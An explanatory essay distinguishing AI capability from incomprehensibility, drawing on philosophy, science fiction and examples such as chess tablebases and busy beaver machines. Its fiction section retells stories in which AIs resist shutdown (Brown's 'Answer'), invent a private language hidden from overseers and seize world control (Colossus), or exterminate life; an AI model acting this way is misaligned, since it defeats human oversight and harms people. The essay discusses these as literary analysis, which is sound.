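# What it would mean for an artificial intelligence to be incomprehensible to humans, and not just more capable

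## What does it mean to call a mind incomprehensible?

To call an artificial intelligence (AI) incomprehensible is to claim that people could not understand it, not just that it outperforms them. Novelists have long written about such machines, and some researchers expect real ones. Others think the idea is confused. The science-fiction writer Greg Egan, the physicist David Deutsch and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson have argued, in different ways and with different reservations, that humans can in principle understand whatever any other mind can. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Colin McGinn think some insights need a different brain from ours.

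In 2011 an online discussion of Egan's views raised an awkward question. Suppose physicists had written down all the laws of nature, and a computer running those laws would produce a superhuman intelligence somewhere in its output. The description would cover everything about that intelligence, so in what sense could it still be incomprehensible?

Someone could know every law that governs a superhuman intelligence and still find it puzzling. Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few simple rules, which anyone can learn in minutes. Yet Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, points out that people still find it very hard to understand how the outcomes arise. But an intelligence could be puzzling in several different ways, and people who debate the subject do not always have the same one in mind.

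### Capability and comprehension

Capability is how well a system achieves goals across many tasks, regardless of how it does so. The idea comes from *Universal Intelligence* (2007), in which Legg and Hutter looked for what psychologists' definitions of intelligence had in common and settled on an agent's ability to "achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They wanted a measure that would apply to a dog, a fly or a piece of software as well as a person. IQ was unsuitable because it only ranks someone against a population of other people.

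One definition of intelligence that Legg and Hutter considered, from a statement signed by 52 experts, included abilities such as reasoning, planning and comprehending complex ideas. Their own definition doesn't list abilities. It treats intelligence as the effect of whatever capacities an agent has, which may include some that humans lack.

*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) still includes this definition among the main candidates. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) objects to the mathematical version's use of Occam's razor to give simple environments more weight than complex ones. That objection does not concern whether an onlooker can follow the agent's methods.

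A superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. So this word, too, is about results.

Comprehension is holding an explanation that one can use to answer new questions. Following or carrying out a series of steps requires less. For example, a pupil dividing 78 by 4 writes a 1, subtracts 4 from 7, brings down the 8 to make 38, writes a 9, subtracts 36 and gets 19, remainder 2. Every step is correct, but the pupil may have no idea why the method works. It works because the 1 stands for ten groups of four, as Wu (2020) explains for teachers in *Misconceptions About the Long Division Algorithm in School Mathematics*. Those ten groups use up 40 of the 78. Nine more fours use up 36 of the remaining 38, so 78 is nineteen fours with 2 left over. A pupil who understands this can answer a question that the steps don't cover, such as what went wrong when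 a classmate gets 18, remainder 6. The classmate missed a group of four that can still be taken from the 6.

Many adults are in the first pupil's position. Baki (2013), in *Pre-service Classroom Teachers' Mathematical Knowledge and Instructional Explanations Associated with Division*, asked 228 trainee primary teachers in Turkey to divide 4057 by 15 and explain the working as they would to a class. Of the 153 who got the answer right, 66 (43%) could not adequately explain why the method works, even though their course had spent three class hours on that. This was one exam question at one university, and some trainees may have understood the method better than they explained it.

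In *Relational Understanding and Instrumental Understanding*, Skemp (1976) called this sort of competence "rules without reasons" and gave an example of how it fails. A boy had learned to multiply decimals by dropping the decimal points, multiplying the whole numbers, and putting the point back so that the answer had as many decimal places as the two original numbers together. He used the same method for division and got 0.08 for 4.8 ÷ 0.6 instead of 8.

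The philosopher Alison Hills, whose account Beisbart borrows, offers a more exact test. She lists six abilities that make up understanding why something is so. Some come easily to anyone who has heard the explanation, such as following it or putting it in one's own words. The more demanding ones include working out what would have happened if the cause had been slightly different, and what would have explained a slightly different result. Car mechanics pass this test because they can make sense of engines they have never seen before, an example given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021). Feeling that one understands is not enough. People often think they know how a helicopter gets its lift, or how pedals drive a bicycle, and turn out to be badly wrong.

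Beisbart takes the point about steps to an extreme case. He imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who knows all the relevant details of the huge number of calculations in a computer simulation and has checked them all. She may still not see which earlier values made a later one come out as it did, or what would have happened if one calculation had gone wrong. In the question from 2011, someone who had the laws of physics, and the patience to run them until the superhuman intelligence appeared, would be in Susan's position.

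### Five senses of the word

A mind is unpredictable if people cannot foresee its particular moves. A strong chess program is unpredictable to almost everybody, but a move that nobody foresaw can still make sense once it is explained. In an example from *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2019), the program might justify sacrificing its queen by showing that the sacrifice forces checkmate in twelve moves. Yampolskiy believes that advanced AI will be incomprehensible, but he still treats unpredictability as separate from incomprehensibility.

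A mind is opaque if people cannot connect its inner mechanism to what it does. Large language models are the obvious current example. Neither users nor engineers can follow, in real time, the steps that lead to an output, according to the Crooked Timber blog post *On Humphreys opacity, reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026). The title refers to Paul Humphreys, the philosopher who did most to bring the word "opacity" into the study of computer simulation. A mind can be opaque even if people can read its mechanism. Yampolskiy observes, for example, that a programmer could convert a neural network into an enormous tree of "if" statements that people still would not understand.

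A plan or result is "unteachable" if people cannot grasp why it succeeds even after someone has shown it to them and explained it. This sense is the closest to Yampolskiy's definition of incomprehensibility. His example is a five-year-old who asks where babies come from and is told a story about a seed and an egg, because the child would not understand an answer that involved DNA.

Philosophers disagree about how easily one person can convey understanding to another by explaining. Someone who is told that a colleague was late because of traffic understands at once, because they already know about roads. Students who have just heard how Type II diabetes works may come away with some true sentences but little understanding. Those who think that telling can transmit understanding say that it depends on whether the listener already has the right background concepts. If they are right, one failed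 explanation is weak evidence that something is unteachable, since the listener may only lack some of that background.

A system is uninterpretable if people cannot assign it any beliefs, aims or meanings. One example would be a signal from space that might be a greeting, a recipe or the hum of a cooling machine, with nothing to favour one reading over the others. Yampolskiy opens his paper with Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that we could not understand a lion even if it could speak, but a real lion is a poor example because anyone who has watched one stalk a zebra knows what it wants.

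Finally, a mind might understand truths that people could not even think, because humans cannot form the necessary concepts. McGinn calls this cognitive closure. A dog, for example, can live for years in a house with a calendar and never be able to wonder about leap years. Closure would make a result unteachable, but a result could also be unteachable for other reasons, such as an explanation too long for anyone to read.

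### Three strengths of "cannot"

Each of these definitions contains a "cannot", and its strength matters a great deal. Humphreys defined a process as opaque to a particular person at a particular time if that person does not then know all the elements that matter. As San Pedro notes in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, the same process may therefore be opaque to someone today and transparent to her once she has learned more. In this weakest sense, "cannot" means "not yet", as with the five-year-old who will eventually understand DNA.

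Humphreys also had a stronger notion, "essential" opacity, for cases where the person's nature makes the knowledge impossible. It doesn't distinguish knowledge that is impossible in practice, within human limits of time, memory and attention, from knowledge that is impossible in principle, however much time and external memory people have. San Pedro quotes him as holding that the computations in most simulations are so fast and complex that no human, or group of humans, can "in practice" reproduce or understand them. This is the first kind of impossibility, because a person with unlimited time, and paper to supplement memory, could get through any finite number of steps.

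Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken's proof of the four-colour theorem shows the difference between what people cannot do in practice and what they cannot do in principle. The theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. The proof relied on a computer to check more than 1,000 configurations, which no one could do by hand in a reasonable time, although a mathematician with centuries to spare could check them all. The philosopher Paul Teller objected that Appel and Haken did survey all the configurations, only with a computer's help. His objection is fair, so any claim about what people cannot do in practice needs to specify the tools they have.

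Some writers care little about whether a mind could be understood in principle, since an understanding that takes longer than the age of the universe to reach is useless. Yampolskiy leans this way. He allows that people with infinite time might belong to the same theoretical class of computing machine as a superintelligence, but he expects them to fail to understand it in practice. He and Egan could both be right on that point, although elsewhere in the same paper Yampolskiy also claims that humans could not understand a superintelligence even in principle.

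Calling a mind incomprehensible can mean that nobody understands it now, that nobody could in practice, or that nobody could even in principle. Each claim implies the ones before it but not the ones after it, so the claim that nobody understands a system now is much weaker than the claim that nobody could.

### A relation between two minds

Whether a mind is incomprehensible depends on who is trying to understand it. Yampolskiy notes that one person may comprehend an explanation that another completely misunderstands. Likewise, a superintelligence that baffled every human might be understandable to a second superintelligence. Its capability would be the same in both cases, because capability depends on the tasks a mind can do.

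By definition, neither capability nor incomprehensibility implies the other. Legg and Hutter remark that brute-force search can handle much of what playing chess requires. Brute-force search can be explained in a paragraph, and a program that uses it can beat people who understand perfectly well how it works. A scrambled program that prints gibberish, on the other hand, may be opaque and uninterpretable and still achieve nothing.

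Great capability might still bring incomprehensibility with it, as a matter of empirical fact or of mathematics, but anyone who thinks so needs to argue for it and say which sense and strength of incomprehensibility the argument is meant to establish. Capability might also make a mind easier to understand, because explaining things to people is itself an intellectual task, and a superintelligence should be better at it than the best human teachers. If its explanations still failed, the obstacle would have to lie in the audience or the subject matter.

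### Another person, and a superhuman AI

People already live among minds that are incomprehensible in some of these senses. Nobody can predict in detail what a close friend will do next, though she will probably turn up for work on Monday. Her brain is opaque to others and to herself. An earlier post at Crooked Timber (2026) treats it as uncontroversial that many brain processes are inaccessible to their owners, who can at most track what goes in and what comes out. Yampolskiy makes the same point with faces, which most people recognise without being able to say how. How firm these limits are depends partly on how far neuroscience gets. McGinn would add that humans cannot, even in principle, understand one part of the problem, the link between the brain and conscious experience.

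And yet she is easy to interpret. When she picks up an umbrella, everyone in the room knows that she expects rain and wants to stay dry. Most of her plans are teachable, because she can explain them, unless she is a specialist and her listener is not. Nobody supposes she has concepts that other humans could not grasp. When people say that they understand her, they usually mean that they can interpret her, and they are usually right. But an easy interpretation can be false. Yampolskiy cites experiments in which split-brain patients, whose brain hemispheres have been surgically disconnected, make up explanations for what they have just done.

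For a superhuman AI, opinion divides roughly as follows.

| People cannot… | Not yet | Not in practice | Not in principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| foresee its moves (unpredictable) | Little dispute | Little dispute | Few defend it |
| connect its mechanism to its behaviour (opaque) | Little dispute, going by current systems | Live dispute | Live dispute |
| grasp why its plans work, even after an explanation (unteachable) | Little dispute | Live dispute | Live dispute |
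| assign it beliefs or aims (uninterpretable) | Doubtful, going by current systems | Live dispute | Live dispute |
| form the concepts it uses (closed) | Little dispute | Live dispute | Live dispute |

The top row is the easiest to settle. Someone who could foresee every move of a better chess player could make those moves herself, and would then be just as good. But if the better player is a program, and she has its code, its inputs and unlimited time, she could work out its next move by running the program by hand, so few people defend the in-principle version. Susan's case suggests that she might still not understand the move.

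The "not yet" entries for teaching and concepts are uncontroversial because history offers many examples. A tenth-century scholar had no concept of electric current and would have needed a lot of preparation to understand a wiring diagram. Egan, Deutsch and Aaronson disagree with Yudkowsky and McGinn mainly about the right-hand column of those two rows, and about whether success there would be worth anything if the middle column were lost. The dispute over opacity is more practical, since researchers are already studying how AI systems work internally and disagree about how much they will manage to understand.

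Interpreting a mind means ascribing beliefs and aims to it. Users often do this, sometimes wrongly, with today's language models, which learned from human writing and answer in human languages. A future system might be harder to interpret. But if nobody could ever ascribe a single belief or aim to it, some philosophers would doubt that it was a mind.

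## How does science fiction portray superhuman AIs, and are its gods incomprehensible?

Science-fiction writers have compared superhuman machines to gods since at least the 1950s, but their stories draw on different kinds of god. In the Olympian portrayal, an AI has human motives but far greater powers. Zeus, for example, can throw lightning and turn himself into a swan, but he acts out of lust, pride and fear of losing his throne, which people can easily understand. Other stories owe more to the God of negative theology, a tradition that mostly describes God by what he is not, because it holds that no creature can grasp his nature.

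Zeus is about as hard to interpret as a bad-tempered king, even though he may be unpredictable and nobody knows how he makes lightning. A story about an AI like Zeus therefore doesn't portray a mind beyond human understanding, even if its characters repeatedly say the AI is incomprehensible.

### Knowing God without comprehending him

Believers who call God incomprehensible also seem to know a good deal about him. Thomas Aquinas addressed this puzzle in the thirteenth century in *How We Know God*, part of his *Summa Theologiae*. He held that God is in himself the most knowable thing, and that the obstacle lies in the knower, just as a bat cannot see the sun because it is too bright for the bat's eyes.

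Aquinas held that the blessed in heaven see what God is, with God's help, although others had concluded that no created mind ever could. The blessed still do not comprehend God, because comprehending something means knowing it as fully as it can be known. Aquinas's example is the theorem that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles. Someone who believes it because wise people say so has missed no part of what it states, but only someone who has the proof comprehends it. God is infinite, so he is infinitely knowable, and no finite mind can know anything infinitely.

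That argument doesn't easily apply to machines because it depends on God being infinite, and an AI built from a finite number of parts would be finite (whether one could escape physical limits is a separate question). Aquinas also defines comprehension very strictly, so people might fail to comprehend an AI in his sense and still understand it well.

The example of the bat that cannot see the sun is more useful, because a knower can be badly matched to a thing that isn't infinite. But a difference in intelligence need not create such a mismatch. Aquinas remarks that a very intelligent person who hears a principle sees many of its consequences at once, while a slower person needs them explained one by one but eventually understands them all. An AI would be incomprehensible in the strong sense only if people could no more understand it than a bat can see the sun.

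### Machines with human motives

In Fredric Brown's short story "Answer" (1954), engineers connect all the computers on ninety-six billion planets and ask the resulting machine whether there is a God. It replies that now there is. A man leaps for the switch, and a bolt of lightning from a cloudless sky kills him and fuses the switch shut. Nobody in the story could explain how the machine does this, but everyone can see that it wants to avoid being turned off.

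The film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), based on a novel by D. F. Jones, makes its computer a little more mysterious. The United States puts Colossus in charge of its nuclear missiles. Early on, when the head of the CIA calls the computer "he", the President tells him not to, because "The next stop is deification." Colossus finds that the Soviet Union has a similar machine, and the two start by exchanging simple arithmetic but soon develop a private language that the scientists cannot read. They merge, take over the world, and set off warheads in their silos when people resist. People can still understand the machine's purpose, because in its final broadcast it says that they built it to prevent war and that it is now doing so.

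In the original *Star Trek* series, Captain Kirk keeps meeting superhuman machines and beating them. The villagers in "The Apple" (1967) feed and worship Vaal, a computer that controls their weather and throws lightning at strangers. In "The Changeling" (also 1967), a space probe called Nomad exterminates any life that it judges imperfect. It destroys itself after Kirk points out that it has made mistakes too. Kirk can win this way only because he understands Nomad's goals and reasoning at least as well as Nomad does.

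Iain M. Banks's Culture novels contain the most fully developed Olympians. The Culture is a civilisation of thirty trillion people, and its ships and habitats are run by Minds, which The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Banks, Iain M* describes as "vast, wry AIs". They give themselves joke names such as *Serious Callers Only*, quarrel, keep secrets from each other, and look after their human passengers rather as people look after pets. In *Excession* (1996), one ship blames itself for the break-up of two of its humans and will not help in a galactic crisis until the other Minds arrange for the couple to meet again. Meanwhile, a group of Minds tricks a cruel alien species into attacking so that there will be an excuse for war. The Minds' guilt, meddling and moral outrage are all familiar to a human reader. Fetlińska (2018), in *The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture Series*, argues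 that humans and machines can live together in the novels because they share emotions, language and storytelling.

The humans of the Culture cannot keep up with its machines. One small drone checks its own systems, surveys its surroundings and reflects on its situation in less than two seconds. That is only a difference in speed, and a patient human could read the transcript. The Minds' favourite pastime is stranger. They invent universes with different physical laws and spend their spare time in them, which Banks places "far beyond the sagacity of the human mind". *What Is It Like to Be a Superintelligent Machine?* (Horgan, 2026) quotes at length a passage in which Banks compares this to tearing a hole in a stuffy grey box and stepping out on top of a mountain. Readers learn, through a view that any hiker has enjoyed, that the experience is wonderful, but they learn nothing about what a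 Mind finds there.

Banks considered why his machines should be so companionable. In *Look to Windward* (2000), some civilisations have tried building AIs without any of their makers' values. These "perfect" AIs almost immediately leave the material universe. The AIs that stay inherited something from their makers, so the people in the novels only deal with AIs whose motives they can recognise. In *A few notes on The Culture*, Banks writes that the AIs who design new Culture AIs make them want to live, to have experiences and to understand things.

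This is a reasonable explanation for one fictional society. Banks went further and argued that hardly any AI would want to fill the universe with copies of itself, because it would find the idea boring: "where is the fun in that?" But boredom evolved in animals, and a machine could be very capable without it. Writing outside novels also gives AIs human traits. *Quantum gods*, from the University of Southampton, raises the question of whether future AIs will develop pride and jealousy, while humans slave in nickel mines and look up in awe at the lightning.

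### Why it is hard to write a character cleverer than oneself

Luke Muehlhauser's *Plenty of Room Above Us* gives two reasons why AIs in films are so often about as intelligent as people. People tend to think of nonhuman things as human, and writers struggle to invent characters smarter than themselves. Muehlhauser admits he isn't smart enough to know how a superintelligent machine would solve a given problem.

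Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, ran into this difficulty early. His story "Bookworm, Run!" (1966) is about an escaped chimpanzee whose brain is linked to a computer. The obvious sequel would have been about the first human with the same enhancement, but when Vinge tried something similar, the editor John W. Campbell rejected it in a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." In his account, which the web page *Vinge law* reproduces, Vinge concludes that writers should keep superhuman characters offstage, or show them as children or in disguise. He later noticed that writers could also show them after they had become senile.

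He came to believe that the whole world would face the same difficulty. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a January 1983 piece in *Omni* magazine as his first published on the subject. In it, he predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own and that the world would then "pass far beyond our understanding". He called this event the Singularity, by analogy with a black hole. He was blunter in a remark preserved by Elon University, saying that after that point things are "completely unknowable".

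Vinge made the full argument ten years later, at a NASA-sponsored symposium. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He thought science-fiction writers had been the first to feel the effects. They used to set their wilder ideas millions of years in the future, but now they saw "an opaque wall across the future" that was quite close. He ended with the physicist Freeman Dyson's definition of God as "what mind becomes when it has passed beyond the scale of our comprehension".

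Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. A "weakly" superhuman mind is a human-like mind that runs much faster. A "strongly" superhuman mind is better in some further way, which he admitted was hard to describe precisely. He suspected that if a dog's mind ran at very high speed, a thousand years of dog life would still not add up to a single human insight. Most speculation about superintelligence, he thought, described only the weak kind, and so does much of *Excession*.

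The dog analogy is a serious argument only if humans are like dogs in the relevant respect, and Vinge's essay mostly assumes they are. His evidence from fiction writing is much weaker than it looks. An author who cannot write out a cleverer character's thoughts has reached a limit on invention, and people routinely understand things they could not have invented. No novelist in 1890 could have written a chapter in which a physicist works out general relativity, but university students now learn the theory from textbooks.

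A writer can portray a mind faster than her own. A detective novelist, for example, knows the solution before she starts and may take weeks to arrange clues that the detective sees through in an instant. But she can't write down an idea she would never have, whether or not she could understand it if someone explained it. Campbell's reason for rejecting the story would therefore hold even if every thought of the amplified human were easy to teach.

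Classics of Science Fiction's *If We Can't Imagine Human Superintelligence Can We Describe It in Fiction* (2025) calls Campbell's position silly, since he had published stories about space travel and atomic bombs long before either existed. This only partly answers him, because he was presumably objecting to a story told from the superintelligence's point of view. A writer can describe a superintelligence from the outside, as with a rocket, by showing what it builds and how people react to it.

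Vinge himself thought people could know some things about what lies beyond his wall. Later in the 1993 essay, he predicts that strongly superhuman minds will communicate far faster than speech allows, copy and merge parts of themselves, and grow or shrink to suit the problem. He also expects some notions of ethics to survive. If he is right about any of this, people can know quite a lot about such minds without comprehending them, as Aquinas believed they could with God.

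### Minds kept offstage

Vinge followed his own advice in *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), where the superhuman minds are called Powers. Ordinary beings know that Powers exist, trade with them occasionally, and have noticed that most of them lose interest in lesser creatures within a few years. Scholars who study them call their subject applied theology. Nobody can say what a Power thinks about or where it goes afterwards. One Power, shortly before its destruction, crams fragments of itself into a man named Pham Nuwen. Pham then acts on knowledge he cannot explain, so he is a good example of someone who carries out steps without comprehending them.

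The main villain, another superhuman entity called the Blight, is easier to understand. It enslaves minds, destroys civilisations and hunts for the one thing that might stop it. Its methods baffle everybody, but the people fleeing from it understand what it wants. A plot needs an enemy with a goal, and by giving the Blight one that readers could follow, Vinge made it largely an Olympian, a god with superhuman powers but familiar motives.

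To make room for the Powers, Vinge changed the physics of the galaxy. Near the centre of his Milky Way, even human-level thought is impossible. Farther out is the Slow Zone, which includes Earth, where human brains work but nothing can travel faster than light and no machine can become superhuman. Beyond it is a region with faster ships and cleverer computers, and Powers can exist only at the outer edge. This was an ingenious way round the opaque wall, because Vinge could write about human adventurers in regions where Powers cannot exist. But it also means that the Powers' minds depend on local laws of nature that our galaxy, as far as anyone knows, does not have. The novel is therefore not evidence that such minds could exist here, or that they would have to break the laws of physics if they did.

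Vinge set *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999) entirely in the Slow Zone. As The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Vinge, Vernor* notes, its readers know something that its characters will never find out, and at the end the surviving humans choose the wrong direction to explore. They think the limits they keep meeting apply everywhere. Any reader of the earlier book sees the mistake at once, so understanding it takes information the characters lack, not greater intelligence.

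Other writers ignore physical limits and give their machines knowledge without any means of getting it. Brown's computer answers the greatest of all questions "without the clicking of a single relay", apparently without doing any computing. A real forecaster, however clever, needs measurements and a process for turning them into a forecast. When a story leaves these out, the machine's foresight is baffling only because there is no method to understand. In Banks's *The Hydrogen Sonata* (2012), by contrast, the Minds can simulate a society accurately enough to predict what it will do. But such a simulation would contain conscious people, and switching it off would kill them, so the Minds often have to rely on educated guesses.

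In Stanisław Lem's *Golem XIV*, people can understand what a superhuman computer says, but not what sort of being it is. The American military builds Golem to plan strategy, but it finds strategy uninteresting and ends up lecturing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Its audience can follow the lectures and argue with them. In one, Golem argues that living things are only a means of copying the genetic code. Instructions for visitors warn that Golem has no personality in any ordinary sense and may put one on for conversation. A related machine, Honest Annie, doesn't talk to people at all. Eventually Golem also falls silent, and the humans never learn whether it has broken down or moved on to something higher.

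*Golem XIV* comes closer than any Culture novel to describing an uninterpretable mind. Golem shows people a personality that is easy to interpret but may be false. But Lem wrote the lectures, so a human had already thought of everything Golem tells its listeners. Lem represents the part of its mind that exceeds theirs only through Golem's silence.

Superhuman characters in science fiction often leave at the end of the story. In the film *Her* (2013), a man called Theodore falls in love with Samantha, an AI who eventually outgrows him. Near the end, she explains that their relationship has become like a book she is reading more and more slowly, until the spaces between the words are "almost infinite". Theodore understands that she loves him and that she is leaving, but he has no idea where she is going.

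Ted Chiang's "Catching Crumbs from the Table", which the science journal *Nature* published in 2000, is unusual because its superhumans stay and the humans have to live alongside them. These superhumans are genetically enhanced people called metahumans, not AIs. The story takes the form of an editorial in a scientific journal that hasn't received a report of original research for twenty-five years. Metahumans now make all the discoveries and share them directly from brain to brain. Human scientists read popular versions of the discoveries in their own language, and take metahuman devices apart in the hope of learning the principles behind them, which they sometimes do.

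The humans in Chiang's story understand many of the results, but late and at second hand. They cannot reach the frontier, and they don't know how much the translations leave out. The story believably portrays something people cannot understand in practice, but it leaves open what they could understand in principle, because the metahumans don't try very hard to explain. The editorial ends by saying that the humans who invented the technology behind metahumans were no smarter than its readers.

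Not every writer of far-future fiction believes in higher minds of this kind. A reader commenting on the 2011 post *Greg Egan and the Incomprehensible* said that in Egan's novels, intelligence can go "down" from ours or "sideways", but there is no meaningful "up".

### Fiction and the expectations of AI developers

Vinge told Salon (1999) that "the people who are making things happen have absorbed science fiction's mind-set". *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* (Boucher and McAvan, 2026) collects remarks about Banks by heads of technology companies that suggest Vinge was right. Elon Musk has called himself a utopian anarchist of the kind Banks described. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind considers the Culture "the best picture of a post-AGI future", meaning life after machines reach human-level general intelligence. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has written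 that "The Culture's values are a winning strategy".

Boucher and McAvan worry that the novels make it seem normal for superintelligent machines to govern on everyone's behalf, and so help to excuse a loss of democratic control. They think fiction gives these executives a ready-made vision they can use to justify their plans, though it doesn't determine what they do. The novelist Charles Stross, whom they quote, is harsher, repeating a joke in which a company proudly announces that it has built the Torment Nexus, from the classic novel *Don't Create the Torment Nexus*.

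If science fiction does influence the executives, it matters whether the superhuman AIs they read about are comprehensible. Someone who expects AIs to resemble Banks's Minds will expect to be able to ask them what they want and understand the answer. That may turn out to be true, but Banks had to assume it so that he could write the Minds as characters.

The political scientist Henry Farrell thinks that both sorts of story mislead. On his blog Programmable Mutter in 2024, he compared people who expect AIs to be reasoning beings to Renaissance magicians, who hoped to bargain with spirits because they assumed spirits had comprehensible goals. He contrasted them with admirers of the horror writer H. P. Lovecraft, who imagine a future ruled by forces that defy reason altogether. This idea is bleaker than negative theology, because Aquinas's God makes perfect sense to himself, while a truly irrational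 universe would contain nothing for even the greatest mind to understand. Farrell thinks AI systems are more like markets and bureaucracies than gods or chaos, since nobody fully understands those institutions but people have learned to live with them and partly control them.

Defenders of these stories value them as thought experiments, often about people. *Star Trek* repeatedly suggested that whole societies will worship anything powerful enough, whether a computer, an alien or, in one episode, the god Apollo. At the end of *Colossus*, the machine tells its creator that he will come to regard it with love. He answers "Never!", but the audience may doubt him. An author can explore reactions like these without knowing how a superhuman mind would think, because only the people in the story have to be convincing. Fiction is a less reliable guide to the machines themselves, since the author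 decides what they will do.

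## Can a mind be far more capable than ours and still be understood?

A machine can be far more capable than people and still be fully understood, at least when its task is narrow. A pocket calculator can instantly divide one ten-digit number by another, which hardly anyone can do unaided, yet anyone who knows why long division works can understand why its answers are right.

People fail to understand some very simple machines that achieve nothing, which counts against the idea that machines usually become harder to understand as they become more capable. There are real examples of all four combinations: capable machines that people understand, capable machines that they don't, and incapable machines of both kinds.

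| | People understand it | People do not understand it |
|---|---|---|
| Far more capable than people at one task | A pocket calculator | A database of perfect chess endgames, in its longest wins |
| Achieves nothing useful | The "fifth busy beaver", a five-rule program that eventually stops | "Antihydra", a six-rule program that may or may not stop |

None of the machines in the table has a mind, and each does only one thing. But people know exactly how each one works, so they can say precisely what they fail to understand.

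### Chess endgames solved backwards

A chess endgame tablebase is a database of every position with a certain small number of pieces on the board. For each position, it lists the result if both sides play perfectly and how many moves a win takes. A program that consults it never misses a win or loses a game it could have drawn.

Programmers build a tablebase by working backwards from checkmate. For king and rook against king, the program first lists every way of placing the three pieces, with either side to move, and marks the positions in which Black is already checkmated. Then it finds every position from which White can reach one of these in a single move, and labels it a win in one. If it is Black's turn and every legal move leads to a position already labelled as a win for White, the program labels the position lost for Black and records how long the best defence lasts. It then looks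 for positions from which White can reach one of those, and keeps working back a move at a time. When it finds nothing new, the positions still without a label are draws. The method is the same for endings with more pieces, but it takes longer, and the program must first complete the smaller tables that captures lead into.

Anyone who knows the rules of chess can learn this in a few minutes. By 2005 programmers had covered all endings with up to six pieces, including the kings, and they have since covered those with seven.

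The results astonished chess players. A king, rook and knight can beat a king and two knights, but from one position the win takes 262 moves. With seven pieces on the board, one forced checkmate takes 549. In another win of more than 500 moves, White's king visits all but twelve squares of the board, and Black holds out until move 508, when the position suddenly collapses. The moves look aimless, and a grandmaster who plays through them understands them hardly better than a beginner would. (Many of these wins would not count in a tournament, where a player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move.)

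Suppose a grandmaster wants to know why White's king went to a particular square on move 200. The correct answer is that whatever Black replies, White can force checkmate sooner than before. She could check any part of this against the endgame table. But it would not help her with the next position, or let her predict what would change if one of Black's pieces stood a square to the left.

Players who learn to checkmate with a bishop and a knight get a much better explanation. They learn to drive the enemy king into a corner of the same colour as the bishop's squares, and they can use this idea from any starting position. Nobody has found a comparable idea for the 500-move wins. The grandmaster is like Susan, the imaginary scientist who has checked every step of a simulation without seeing why it came out as it did. The grandmaster even knows why the method that produced the moves must work,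 but still doesn't understand the moves.

The moves may still be teachable, because an explanation might exist that nobody has found. Players sometimes find one. ChessBase's *Frederic's chess tales* describes how Peter Leko, who later challenged for the world championship, lay in bed as a boy working out how to win a difficult ending. At breakfast he announced that he had found the strategy, and he proved it by playing flawlessly against the computer.

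### A six-rule machine that nobody can settle

A Turing machine is an imaginary computer that reads and writes 0s and 1s on an endless tape divided into cells. At each step, it follows one rule from a short list. The rule specifies what to write in the current cell, which way to move and which rule to use next, depending on whether the cell holds a 0 or a 1. One instruction tells the machine to halt, but the machine may never reach it.

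In the busy beaver game, researchers take all the machines with a given number of rules and start each one on a tape full of 0s. Some run forever. Of those that halt, the winner is the one that runs longest. The winner with five rules, called the fifth busy beaver, halts after 47,176,870 steps.

That machine's arbitrary-looking rules carry out a simple calculation, which the mathematician Pascal Michel identified in 1993, as Brubaker explains in *Why Busy Beaver Hunters Fear the Antihydra*. The machine starts with 0 and divides it by 3. If the remainder is 0 or 1, it uses one of two short formulas to get a new number and repeats the process. If the remainder is 2, it halts. Since a third of all numbers leave a remainder of 2, it would typically halt after about three rounds, but from 0 it happens to take 15. Anyone who knows this can work out what would happen from a different starting number.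 People therefore understand the fifth busy beaver well, although it is useless.

With one more rule, it can be too hard for anyone to settle whether a machine halts. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra*, the contributor mxdys first reported the odd behaviour of a six-rule machine, Antihydra, in June 2024, and another contributor, Racheline, soon worked out what it calculates. Antihydra starts with the number 8 and repeatedly multiplies by one and a half, rounding down to a whole number, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135, 202 and so on. It halts if it has ever produced more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones.

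Antihydra will almost certainly never halt. Odd and even numbers seem to turn up about equally often, and researchers have followed the sequence for more than 270 billion rounds without seeing anything close to the imbalance that would make it halt. If the numbers behaved like coin tosses, the chance of Antihydra halting after that would be less than one in a number with 28 billion digits. But the numbers are not random, because each one determines the next, and nobody has proved that odd numbers won't start to dominate.

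The puzzle resembles the Collatz conjecture, which dates from 1937. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd. ProofAtlas, a website where AI agents work together on mathematics, still lists the full conjecture as open, although it reports partial progress in September 2026.

AI has helped with many other six-rule machines. BusyBeaverWiki's monthly newsletter, *TMBR* (2026), credits AI for much of a sharp rise in the number of machines researchers settled that September. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* counts 608 still undecided at the end of October, treating equivalent machines as one. Nobody had identified the six-rule winner by late November. Doing so would require settling Antihydra.

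Antihydra is partly understood, since anyone can calculate its next number and there is good reason to expect it to run for ever. Another six-rule machine is harder to predict. Researchers estimate that it has a two in five chance of halting and will otherwise fall into a repeating pattern, so a bet on the outcome is not much better than a coin toss.

Faster computers alone would not remove the difficulty. If a machine halts, running it for long enough will show that it does, but no amount of running can show that a machine never will. That takes a proof, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no single procedure can settle the question for every program (Quanta Magazine, 2025). In *Complex Novelty*, Yudkowsky suggests that the endless series of busy beavers may contain an endless supply of new insights, though he calls the argument suggestive, not conclusive.

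Some evidence also counts against a link between performance and obscurity. Brubaker writes that the most notable five- and six-rule machines studied so far, including the longest-running ones known to halt, all have fairly simple descriptions. Some researchers had expected the longest-running machines to be tangled programs with no simple description.

### Predicting the win but not the moves

People can predict every step Antihydra takes but cannot prove whether it will ever halt. With a strong chess player, people can predict that she will win but not which moves she will make.

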